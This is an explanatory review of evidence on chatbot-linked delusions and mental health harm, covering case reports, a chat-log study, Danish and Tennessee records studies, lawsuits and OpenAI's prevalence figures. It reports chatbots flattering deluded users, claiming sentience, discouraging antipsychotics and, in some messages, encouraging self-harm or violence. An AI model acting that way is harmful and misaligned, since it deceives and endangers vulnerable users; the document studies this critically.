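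Recreational drugs offer a clearer explanation for a British case described in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026). A man in his 30s with no psychiatric history took psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at a recreational event. He then slept about five hours in total over six nights and came to believe that his brain had been perfected. The ChatGPT conversation he shared with his doctors began after he took the drugs. Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause of his mania and call any contribution from ChatGPT speculative.

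The transcript suggests that ChatGPT interfered with his treatment. It gave him some sensible advice, such as getting enough sleep and not leaving his job without a plan. But it also told him, "Your brain isn’t fried. It’s finally unboxed." When he asked about mania, it replied that people with mania usually lack insight, whereas he was "checking in". It discouraged him from taking olanzapine, an antipsychotic that emergency department doctors had prescribed, and when he refused the drug, he cited a chatbot's advice. He accepted it once he was on the ward, so the delay was probably short.

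The patient's care plan included the instruction "no ChatGPT", and he improved over the next two weeks. By then he was also taking olanzapine, sleeping normally and no longer using drugs. He later stopped the olanzapine and still recovered, which suggests that medication doesn't explain the whole improvement. But he was staying off drugs as well as limiting his chatbot use, so his recovery doesn't show which of these helped.

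In the third case, heavy chatbot use cannot have been the original cause, because the delusion came first. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who already believed that online media were sending him coded messages when doctors diagnosed a first episode of psychosis. After six weeks on an antipsychotic, he had improved little and had begun spending most evenings with a chatbot he called Noah. It agreed with him that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip doses.

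His doctors switched him to long-acting injections, so he no longer had to decide each day whether to take a pill. They also agreed with him on limits to his chatbot use. His delusions weakened over about three months, and his stability closely tracked whether he had his injections. This is consistent with missed doses being the main problem. He might have skipped them even without Noah's encouragement, since people with psychosis often don't believe they are ill. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas call the chatbot only a likely contributor. The agreed plan also included deleting his chat history, which may have helped him, but an investigator would want a copy first, with his permission.

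### What 19 users' chat logs contained

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages from 4,761 conversations, taken from the chat logs of 19 users who had reported psychological harm or whose families had reported it. The Stanford-led team found them through an online survey, journalists and the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people who say AI has harmed them emotionally. Nine logs included pseudoscientific theories and nine included discussions of AI sentience. One of the users died by suicide. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, though the researchers couldn't identify the model nine of the users had talked to.

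After reading samples from the logs, the team settled on 28 codes for things a user or chatbot might do in a message, such as expressing suicidal thoughts or claiming to be sentient. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then checked every message against the relevant codes. People reviewed 560 of these judgements and agreed with 78% of them. Two researchers also read every message the model flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 flagged as suicidal but only 82 of the 133 flagged as violent. The rates for the other codes are therefore approximate.

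Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of theirs. In all but one of the logs, the chatbot claimed to have feelings or otherwise presented itself as sentient. More than 45% of all messages showed signs of delusion under a broader count, which included talk of spiritual awakening and chatbots' exaggerated claims about their own abilities. Gemini's judgements about exaggerated abilities agreed with people's barely more often than chance, so the 45% is less reliable than the narrower figures.

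The paper reports that chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of their messages, though its introduction gives the figure as more than 80%. In 37.5% of messages, they attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. The sycophancy total also includes replies that summarised what the user had said, which made up 36.3% of chatbot messages. Good therapists also summarise what people tell them, so the total overstates how much of the conversation was flattery.

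After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages, allowing for how far the conversation had already progressed. Conversations also lasted longer after chatbots claimed to be sentient, exaggerated their abilities or told users that their ideas had grand significance. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim sentience. Such replies may keep people talking, but people already attached to a chatbot are probably more likely both to say something romantic and to stay, which would produce the same pattern.

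The researchers also examined what chatbots wrote within three messages of a user expressing suicidal or violent thoughts. Some replies fit more than one row of the table.

| Chatbot's response | After suicidal or self-harm thoughts (69 messages) | After violent thoughts (82 messages) |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the user's feelings | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| Discouraged harm or, for self-harm, pointed to outside help | 56.4% | 16.7% |
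| Encouraged or facilitated harm | 9.9% | 33.3% |

In one sentence of the paper, Moore and colleagues write that chatbots encouraged violence in 17% of cases. They give the figure as a third in both the introduction and their online summary, so they probably mistakenly used the rate at which chatbots discouraged violence. In one exchange, a user who believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend said he would find a way to kill the people responsible. The chatbot suggested that he first try to resurrect her and then, if he still wanted revenge, take it with her beside him.

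These are percentages of messages, not people, so a few users could account for most of the messages. The 9.9% is only about seven messages, though any one of them could be dangerous.

### What follows from studying people who report harm

Moore and colleagues excluded chat logs that showed no signs of delusion, so their study can't show how often heavy chatbot use leads to delusions. It also has no comparison group of heavy users who stayed well, so it can't show whether the chatbots responded differently to the users in the study than to others.

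Suppose chatbots flatter deluded users in 70% of messages. If the figure is the same for people who use chatbots as heavily but stay well, the amount of flattery doesn't explain who becomes deluded. If it is 30% for those healthy users, flattery is more likely to be a cause, though deluded users might also get more flattery because they make grander claims.

Recruitment also affects who is missing from the study. A man who still believes that his chatbot is a goddess is unlikely to answer an advertisement about chatbot harm, and someone whose chatbot talked them out of a delusion has no reason to. Volunteers from a support group may already blame the chatbot, which could influence how they remember their earlier health. The messages don't rely on memory because users wrote them at the time, but the study had little medical information and no formal diagnoses. Only four participants gave details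 such as age and gender. *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues, 2026) adds interviews with nine people who say they went through such spirals, but they also selected themselves.

Even a selected sample can establish that something happens. The logs show that widely used chatbots have encouraged delusions and violence in real conversations. Simulations such as the Bayesian model could only suggest that this happens.

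### Cause, amplifier or new content

In 2023, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University in Denmark, raised the possibility of chatbot-related delusions. He suggested that the "cognitive dissonance" of talking to something that seems like a real person, while knowing it isn't one, might fuel delusions in people prone to psychosis (Fortune, 2026). He also thought that the technology's complexity leaves room for paranoia about how it works, according to Augustin and colleagues. The UCSF case fits his hypothesis fairly well, since the woman had several risk factors. He has since said that a study of Danish health records supports his concern about people with mental illness.

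Other psychiatrists make a stronger claim about causation. Nielsen and Osler note that Preda, for example, uses the term "AI-induced psychosis" and calls it a complex clinical syndrome. Kumari and Otermans (2026), in *Chatbot psychosis*, write that the phenomenon "is no longer just a hypothesis" and call for research into the personal and AI-related factors behind it. But cases can be real without the chatbot having caused them. Pierre and colleagues point out that people in press reports who seem to have had no psychiatric history may have had undiagnosed symptoms.

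Many researchers favour the view that chatbots amplify an existing vulnerability. Olisaeloka and colleagues describe a loop in which a lonely or unwell person confides in a chatbot, receives agreement and relies on it more. They add that early symptoms may cause the heavy use. Augustin and colleagues propose an "amplification spiral" in which the chatbot copies the user's language, builds new material from the user's ideas and history, and validates the result. In the British case, ChatGPT went well beyond agreeing with the man and offered branding suggestions for his spiritual revelations. Augustin and colleagues present the spiral as a hypothesis and wrote in June 2026 that no reported case had established causation.

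Hospital records give this view some support. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, found 28 patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee whose notes described chatbot use that worsened psychosis. The researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 patients, become the object of a delusion in six, and brought on new symptoms in three who were previously healthy. They left one patient uncategorized.

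Seventeen of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with three of 17 patients with psychotic disorders whose notes mentioned only neutral chatbot use, such as looking up recipes. People may be especially vulnerable early in the illness, but doctors may also look harder for a trigger when someone first becomes psychotic. Most of the 28 had received psychiatric treatment before, so the psychotic episode was not usually their first mental health problem. Bergson and colleagues worked from clinical notes without chat logs, so their categories depend heavily on what each doctor asked and wrote down.

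Nielsen and Osler, at the universities of Copenhagen and Exeter, doubt that these cases represent a new disorder. They argue that grandiose, persecutory and romantic delusions are familiar, and that chatbots mainly supply new content for them. They call this "old wine in new bottles", a phrase from an earlier dispute about technology in delusions. In 1810, a London physician described James Tilly Matthews, who believed that a machine called an "air loom" was influencing him. Later patients had delusions about radio, television and satellites. A psychiatrist who groups patients by the content of their delusions may overlook the difference between schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and a brief episode, which can need different treatment.

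Pierre et al. and Augustin et al. reply that earlier technologies couldn't respond to people's delusions. A radio couldn't answer a listener who thought it was speaking to him, but a chatbot can answer a user who asks whether to take olanzapine. Nielsen and Osler accept much of this. They don't think chatbots are harmless, and they suggest that conversations with them may aggravate existing problems.

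They are more sceptical that chatbots can cause psychosis from scratch. They argue that so many people use chatbots that doctors might expect to see far more cases if this were possible. This is a good argument against a common effect but a weak one against a rare effect. If chatbots triggered psychosis in one user in 100,000 each year, a city with 500,000 users would have five extra cases a year, hidden among many more that had nothing to do with chatbots.

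Nielsen and Osler also object that "AI-induced psychosis" makes causation sound too simple, much as "job loss psychosis" would. Psychiatric illness usually has several causes, even when a drug is one of them. But a chatbot could still matter as one of several causes if the person would have stayed well without it.

Nielsen and Osler propose that chatbots may change a person's sense of what is real, and not only particular beliefs, which they call "existential drift". A friend sees the world from a different position and sometimes disagrees, which helps to keep a person in touch with a shared reality. A chatbot seems to offer the same company without an independent view, so a user might feel understood and connected while moving further from everyone else. The British patient's recollection fits this description, since he felt attached to the chatbot and began to ignore his family, friends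 and doctors. Nielsen and Osler call the idea speculative and don't offer a way to measure it. They also say that such drift need not amount to psychosis, which would probably require other vulnerabilities.

If chatbots only supply new content for delusions, the number and severity of psychotic episodes should stay the same while their themes change. If chatbots amplify illness, vulnerable people who use them heavily should become ill earlier, have worse episodes or stop treatment more often than similar people who don't. If chatbots can cause psychosis on their own, some heavy users who have no risk factors and would otherwise have stayed well should become ill. A UCSF and Stanford project plans to compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records, which should at least help establish whether the chatbot use or the illness came first.

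## Reading the lawsuits over deaths and mental health crises

A lawsuit can reveal evidence that a doctor's case report can't, because courts can order companies to hand over complete chat logs and internal safety tests. So far, though, the public has mostly seen one side's account in the chatbot cases.

As of early December 2026, no court is known to have found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury. Moen (2026) reached that conclusion in *ai chatbot lawsuits* on 25 October, using federal court records and attorneys general's websites. The review comes from an app maker and could have missed a state court case, though a first verdict would probably have been widely reported. On 3 December, *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (The News International, 2026) still described the private claims against Character.AI as allegations.

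### What each stage of a case can show

| Stage or document | What it is | What it shows about harm |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | The account of the person suing, written by lawyers | Allegations, though dates and quotations give others something to check |
| Quoted transcript | Messages that one side has selected | Good evidence that the chatbot wrote those words, but not of what came before or after |
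| Company's answer | The company's admissions, denials and defences | Admissions are informative; denials are as partisan as the complaint |
| Ruling that a case may proceed | A judge's decision that the allegations, if true, could support a legal claim | Nothing about whether they are true |
| Settlement | An agreement that ends the case | Very little, because companies settle both strong and weak claims |
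| Finding of fact | A judge's or jury's conclusion after both sides have tested the evidence | The strongest legal evidence, but usually about one person |

Even when a jury in an American civil case makes a finding of fact, it usually has to decide only whether a claim is more likely true than not. A company can also win for reasons unrelated to whether its chatbot caused harm, for example because the law did not require it to protect the person who was hurt.

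### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued in a Florida federal court on 22 October 2024 over the death by suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. The defendants included Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI; its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas; and Google, which had licensed the company's technology and rehired the founders.

Garcia alleged that her son began using Character.AI in April 2023 and became addicted within a couple of months. He grew withdrawn, spent more time alone in his room and quit the school basketball team. He talked mostly to characters based on *Game of Thrones*, and wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without one of them. A therapist diagnosed anxiety and a disruptive mood disorder. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it, exchanged messages with the character and died soon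 afterwards.

If those dates are right, the chatbot use came before the decline, so it is a possible cause. But mood disorders often begin in the teenage years, and a boy who is becoming depressed may retreat into an app. The therapist blamed social media without knowing about Character.AI, so that opinion is weak evidence for or against the chatbot's role. Losing the phone may also have distressed him, perhaps because it cut him off from a chatbot he had come to depend on.

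In the last exchange quoted in the case, Setzer asked the character what it would say if he could come home right now, and it replied, "please do my sweet king". The messages are good evidence that the chatbot was continuing a romantic role-play with a child. They are harder to interpret as encouragement of suicide, because neither mentions it. Their meaning depends on earlier conversations in which, according to his mother, he had confided suicidal thoughts.

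The public can't check the rest of that conversation. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, Garcia (2025) told a Senate subcommittee that her lawyers had reviewed other things her son wrote in his final minutes, but that she had not been allowed to see them because Character Technologies claimed them as trade secrets.

### What the judge decided in May 2025

The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge must accept the factual allegations as true and decide whether they could support a legal claim. Conway wrote in her order, which Garcia attached to her testimony, that she was accepting them as true. She dismissed one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress, partly because the alleged conduct was directed at Setzer, not his mother. She let the others proceed, including product liability, negligence, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices.

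Product liability law can make a company pay for injuries from a defective product, but courts don't usually treat words and ideas as products. Conway allowed claims about the app's design, such as its alleged lack of age checks, but not claims about the ideas its characters expressed. Goldman argues in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that this distinction is illusory, because nobody can discuss the app's defects without discussing what the app does. Sycophancy is hard to classify because it results from how a developer trains a chatbot, which sounds like design, but users encounter it only as words.

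The defendants also argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred all the claims. Conway agreed that Character Technologies could rely on its users' right to receive speech. But she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage", according to a news report published by Middle Tennessee State University. Goldman thinks words strung together are obviously speech, and he expected the defendants to raise the point again once the court had heard more evidence.

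The deception claim is the one most closely related to false confidence. Garcia alleged that many characters insisted they were real people and that some posed as mental health professionals. Her son had talked to one that presented itself as a licensed therapist. Conway noted that Garcia never specifically alleged that her son believed the mental health characters were licensed, but let the claim proceed because Garcia had alleged that he believed the characters were real.

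Conway also allowed the claims against Google to continue. She reasoned that Google might have known the product was dangerous, because its employees had raised concerns about similar technology in 2021. Goldman points out that she could not consider evidence of any later improvements, which might have changed the result.

### The settlement and the questions it left open

On 7 January 2026, the parties told the court they had agreed in principle to settle, according to Moen. Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* reports that Google and Character Technologies were settling several suits over injuries to young users, including the suicides of two teenagers. A California court approved a wider settlement in July. On 15 October, Garcia's side dismissed her case with prejudice, so she can't bring the same claims again. Three other families' suits against the company also ended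 that month.

The settlement terms are not in the public court record. The companies may have settled because they expected to lose or because they wanted to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial. American evidence rules generally prevent lawyers from using a settlement to prove that a claim was valid, partly because people can settle for many reasons.

No court decided whether Character.AI was defective, whether it contributed to Setzer's death, or whether Google and the founders shared any responsibility. Conway did not decide whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. The settlement also removed the most obvious way for the unseen messages to become public.

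### The Character.AI bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, three days before Garcia's case formally ended. Chapter 11 lets an American company keep operating while a court supervises how it deals with its debts. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reported that the company had more than $50 million in debt and attributed its bankruptcy to high development costs. The lawsuits probably added to its costs, but the bankruptcy is not evidence that their claims were true.

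The company named the winners of an auction on 2 December, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition bid more than $32 million, in cash and other consideration, for the app, the brand and the AI models. The News International puts the cash part at $24.7 million and reports that state regulators are opposing the deal. Disney bid $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property. Both sales still need court approval, and a hearing is due on 7 and 8 December.

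Character Technologies wants to sell its assets free of existing claims, according to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). If the court agrees, people with those claims would generally have to seek money from what remains of the company, not from the buyer. The buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18, which protects their privacy. But their chats may also be the best record of what happened to them, so someone would need to preserve a copy for future investigators.

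### Private suits against OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They alleged that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from turning to his family. OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer that November. It said that ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that his suicidal thoughts began before he used it, and that he had broken the company's terms of use.

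Both sides could be right about the transcript, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline many times and still write something dangerous in between. Someone with the complete log could check whether the warnings continued as his condition worsened. Even if his suicidal thoughts began earlier, ChatGPT could have made them worse. As of 25 October 2026, Moen had found no ruling that held a chatbot company liable, so the Raines' allegations remained unproved.

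Other people sued OpenAI in California during 2026:

- A Canadian mother sued in June over her daughter's suicide, as Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* reports.
- A man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT drove him deeper into his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*.
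- A Florida pastor alleges that inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay care until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes the suit.
- The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

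The two medical cases may be the easiest to test. A doctor can judge from the chat log whether the advice was wrong, and medical records can show when the person changed a medicine or sought help. The court would still have to decide what the person would have done without ChatGPT. In the bipolar case, the man was having delusions before he shared them with the chatbot, so he claims that it made an existing illness worse.

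Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that sues technology companies, announced three more suits in October. One concerns Mathias Habib, who died by suicide at 15. His lawyers say ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. They also say he had no history of mental health problems and that police found no family or emotional cause. In the other two suits, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT made them psychotic. Hill had wanted to communicate with a dead loved one, and Works an authoritative source of information.

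The claim that ChatGPT raised the subject unprompted is useful because it can be checked against the chat log. The police finding is weaker evidence that ChatGPT was the cause, because teenagers can hide depression from their families and their depression may go unrecorded. It is also unclear how much Habib used the chatbot. His father refers to "a few conversations" over three months, while one of the family's lawyers describes months of conversations.

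### The state suits

Kentucky sued Character Technologies in January 2026, accusing the company of endangering children and misleading the public about its safety. Bankruptcy usually pauses private lawsuits, but states can generally continue cases that enforce consumer-protection laws. They can't, however, collect damages outside the bankruptcy process.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia did so on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight October suits share the same lawyers and contain long identical passages. The suits are therefore closer to one set of allegations than to eight independent investigations, although eight courts will judge them separately. Moen found no rulings in any of the state cases against OpenAI by 25 October.

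States can also investigate before they sue, sometimes by jointly issuing a subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony. A subpoena can uncover valuable evidence, but issuing one shows only that officials want information.

The states mainly claim that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially to parents, when it was harmful, and falsely described it as "trustworthy and reliable". They cite a broken promise by OpenAI to spend more of its computing power on safety research, and the 12+ and 13+ age ratings it claimed for the app. A state can usually win a consumer-protection case by showing that a company's statements were likely to mislead people, without proving that the product injured anyone in particular. A state's victory might therefore be weak evidence that ChatGPT damaged users' mental health. Garcia had a harder task, because she had to show that the deception caused actual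 damage.

Other claims are about chatbots being designed to please users. The states argue that ChatGPT's sycophancy and imitation of human emotion show that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users and make them dependent. Garcia made similar claims about Character.AI, and Hill's and Works's lawyers also blame a design that exploits users' emotions. But sycophancy alone is weak evidence of intent, because ordinary training on people's preferences can produce it by accident. Internal documents showing that executives knew about the sycophancy and kept it to increase use would be much stronger evidence.

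The states also allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to hurt themselves or others. These allegations overlap with the pastor's case and the epilepsy case. Experiments can show how often a chatbot gives such answers, but a court deciding an individual case needs to know what the chatbot told that person and whether they acted on it. The state suits also cover matters with little direct connection to mental health, such as the collection of children's data and AI agents that hacked other companies.

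### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. It told Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, that users under 18 need a parent's permission, that ChatGPT reminds people to take breaks, and that outside experts review its behaviour. It also said that nearly nine in ten teenage users use ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on it.

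Those figures suggest that most teenagers don't use ChatGPT heavily, but we can learn little from them about the few who do. If 99 teenagers used it for 10 minutes a day and one used it for eight hours, the average would still be under 15 minutes. A teenager who uses it for homework may also confide in it at night.

In a separate case, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. A dismissal on those grounds would not settle whether ChatGPT influenced the gunman.

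ChatGPT has also changed since many of the alleged events. OpenAI introduced a version for teenagers in August 2026, and all the incidents in the state suits may predate it, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The states reply that the current version may be just as dangerous, and Common Sense Media said in October that some of the new protections don't work as intended. A court could find that an earlier version was unsafe without deciding whether the current one is.

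## Estimating how many people are harmed

Lawsuits and case reports describe one person at a time, so they can't show whether chatbots harm hundreds of people or millions. An estimate needs the number of people harmed, the total number of users in the group they came from, the period covered, and a comparison group of similar people who didn't use a chatbot.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 36 of every 100,000 chatbot users have a first psychotic episode in a year, compared with 30 of every 100,000 similar people who don't use chatbots. The calculation is:

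people harmed = (rate among users − rate among similar non-users) × number of users

An excess of six episodes per 100,000 users gives 48,000 people a year among 800 million users. Without the comparison group, a researcher might blame chatbots for all 288,000 episodes among users. The 48,000 is a net figure, so if chatbots triggered ten episodes per 100,000 users and prevented four, the calculation would still give six.

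None of the widely quoted figures has all four parts.

### OpenAI's weekly estimates

The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which the company published that October.

| Possible signs of | Share of users in a given week | Share of messages | Number of people, with 800 million weekly users |
|---|---|---|---|
| A psychosis or mania emergency | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
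| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (also counts suicidal thoughts and indirect signs) | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The post gives only percentages. OpenAI's chief executive had recently put the number of weekly users at 800 million, according to Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics. The technology newsletter Platformer combined the percentages with that figure, and 0.07% of 800 million is 560,000 people. Adding up the last column would count some people more than once, because one user can show several kinds of signs.

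To find these users, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what each problem looks like in a conversation, and an automated system flagged conversations that seemed to match. Nobody interviewed or diagnosed the users. OpenAI acknowledges that the system wrongly flags some people, as any test for a rare condition does.

An invented example shows how much false alarms could matter. Of a million users, 300 show signs of psychosis or mania, and the system flags 240 of them. It also wrongly flags 460 of the other 999,700, or fewer than one in 2,000. In total, it flags 700 people, or 0.07% of users, but about two thirds of those flags are wrong. OpenAI doesn't say what share of its flags are correct, and it warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

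OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users but gave no new rates. Applying the earlier rate of 0.07% to 900 million gives 630,000 users, but the rate may have changed as the users and models changed.

### Why 560,000 is not the number of people harmed

OpenAI's figure counts people who seem unwell while using ChatGPT. Some may have become ill because of it, some were ill already, and some may have got useful help from it.

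Any group of 800 million people would include many who are unwell. Schizophrenia affects roughly 0.3% of people worldwide and bipolar disorder roughly 0.5%. Most people with these conditions are not acutely ill in a given week. But if ChatGPT's users resembled the general population, and one in eleven of those with either condition showed signs of psychosis or mania in a chat that week, they alone would account for the 0.07%.

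The figure for suicidal planning is also plausible even if ChatGPT has no effect on it. In American government surveys, about 5% of adults report serious thoughts of suicide in the past year, and between 1 and 2% report making a plan. If 1.5% of people plan suicide at some point in a year, and each does so for about five weeks, then around 0.15% are planning it in any given week.

These comparisons are rough, because ChatGPT's users differ from the general population in age and nationality, and many people in crisis wouldn't mention it to a chatbot. They show that OpenAI's numbers could arise even if ChatGPT had harmed no one, but they are too imprecise to rule out tens of thousands of extra cases caused by it. Emotional attachment to ChatGPT can't be compared with a rate in the general population, because only users can have it. Researchers would have to compare users and non-users on something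 both can experience, such as loneliness.

The 560,000 figure also leaves people out. The man who replaced his table salt with bromide may never have triggered a flag, because a question about chloride is not a sign of psychosis. The next week's count would also miss someone who became delusional and then stopped using ChatGPT, and anyone using a different chatbot.

The number of distressed people who received a bad reply would be a better guide to harm. OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 cut unsatisfactory replies by 65% in difficult mental health conversations, but it doesn't say how common they were before or after. It also reports that the updated model failed about 8% of a set of test conversations. OpenAI chose test conversations that were especially likely to go wrong, so the 8% rate can't be applied to the 560,000 people to estimate how many received a bad reply.

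### Mixing up weeks, months, people and conversations

The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain* multiplies the billion people it says used ChatGPT in a month by 0.07% to get close to 700,000 people, but 0.07% is a weekly rate. If 560,000 people show signs each week, the total over four weeks could be anywhere from 560,000, if they are always the same people, to 2.24 million, if they are different people every week. The monthly figure depends on how long each episode lasts and how often the person uses ChatGPT during it, which OpenAI's figures don't show.

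Rates per conversation have a similar problem. Anthropic and the University of Toronto analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found rare cases of what they call "reality distortion", according to a Sky News report quoted by Stephen (2026). BGR's *Is AI Psychosis Real?* reports that severe "disempowerment", the researchers' broader category, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

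The same rate of severe conversations can mean very different numbers of people harmed. Suppose 1,000 people have ten conversations each, and ten of those 10,000 conversations are severe. If each severe conversation involves a different person, 1% of users are affected, but if one person has all ten, only 0.1% are. Heavy users have more conversations in which something can go wrong, so a rate per conversation is a poor measure of how many people are at risk.

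### The Danish records study

One advantage of hospital records is that a clinician has met the patient. Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard, of Aarhus University, used records from the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region, which has about 1.4 million inhabitants. They searched 10.7 million notes on 53,974 patients, written from September 1, 2022 to June 12, 2025, for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 likely misspellings that ChatGPT had suggested.

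The search found 181 notes on 126 patients. Two of the researchers read the notes independently, settled disagreements by discussion, and judged that 38 patients had possibly been harmed. The main problem was delusions in 11 of them, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six, and an eating disorder in five. Other main problems, including mania, obsessions or compulsions, depression and anxiety, each affected fewer than five patients. The researchers withheld the exact numbers to protect the patients' identities.

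Some of the notes described harms similar to those other researchers have reported or predicted. For example, patients had used chatbots to count calories, or used them compulsively to relieve obsessions, which fits Abbasi Jondani's argument about reassurance.

The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that might help them, such as learning about their illness, talking through problems or easing loneliness. Another 20 used them for practical tasks. Comparing the 38 with the 32 can't establish whether chatbots do more harm than good, because staff have more reason to record chatbot use that feeds a delusion than use that eases loneliness.

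Aarhus University's *New research* stresses that the study doesn't establish cause and effect. In it, Østergaard still argues that researchers know enough to call chatbots risky for people with severe mental illness, such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. The warning is a reasonable precaution, since most patients lose little by limiting chatbot use, but the study can't show how large the risk is.

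### Why two figures of 0.07% match

Thirty-eight out of 53,974 is 0.07%, the same as OpenAI's figure for psychosis and mania, but this match does not necessarily mean that either figure confirms the other. Bergson and colleagues made a similar comparison in their study of hospital records in Tennessee, writing that their estimate of 0.013% "converges" with OpenAI's figures.

| | OpenAI | Aarhus University | Bergson and colleagues |
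|---|---|---|---|
| Numerator | Users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | 38 patients with possible harm of any kind | 28 patients with a psychotic disorder whose notes describe chatbot use that worsened psychosis |
| Denominator | Everyone who used ChatGPT | 53,974 psychiatric patients | 215,712 patients receiving mental health care |
| Period | One week | Over two and a half years | Over three years |
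| Similar non-users for comparison | None | None | None |
| Result | 0.07% | 0.07% | 0.013% |

The Danish rate matches OpenAI's by coincidence. Only 11 of the 38 patients had delusions as their main problem, and fewer than five had mania, so the Danish rate for the problems that OpenAI counted is below 0.03%. The periods also differ greatly. If the Danish researchers had looked at a single week, they would probably have found nobody or almost nobody.

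The Tennessee figure of 0.013% is close to OpenAI's 0.01%, but OpenAI's is a share of messages, while Bergson and colleagues counted patients. Their rate would double if it included another 28 patients who had delusions involving AI but no recorded chatbot use. The rate is also a share of everyone receiving mental health care, most of whom presumably don't have a psychotic disorder. It would be higher as a share of patients with psychotic disorders alone.

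### Cases that doctors never record

Both hospital studies almost certainly missed cases. The Danish clinicians did not routinely ask about chatbots, and only 126 patients, or 0.23%, had a note that mentioned one. Surveys suggest that many more people use them. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* cites surveys of the public in Germany and the UK and of chatbot users in the United States, in which roughly 25 to 50% of respondents used chatbots for mental health. Shah and Morrin cite an October 2025 survey in which over a third of UK adults had used them for this purpose.

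Østergaard calls the recorded cases "the tip of the iceberg". If only a tenth of the Danish patients used a chatbot during the study, that would be about 5,400 people, of whom about one in 43 would appear in the records as a user. If unrecorded users were harmed as often as recorded ones (38 out of 126, or 30%), about 1,600 patients would have been harmed, or 3% of all the patients. That is probably far too high, because staff are more likely to hear about chatbot use that causes trouble. But the gap between 38 and 1,600 shows how little we can learn about the true number from the records.

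Asking patients whether they use a chatbot would find only some of the missing cases. Kahlon and colleagues note that some patients disclose their chatbot use but not what they have told the chatbot. A doctor might hear that a patient uses ChatGPT for work and never learn that its replies also support his belief that the neighbours are watching him.

A researcher interviewed by the Harvard Gazette (2026) infers from the small number of known cases that AI very rarely sets off psychosis. Part of the researcher's reasoning is that people don't arrive at hospital saying that AI caused their illness. The conclusion may well be right, and Bergson and colleagues found only three patients whose symptoms seemed to have begun that way. But what patients say on arrival is weak evidence for it, because people who are still deluded are unlikely to blame the chatbot.

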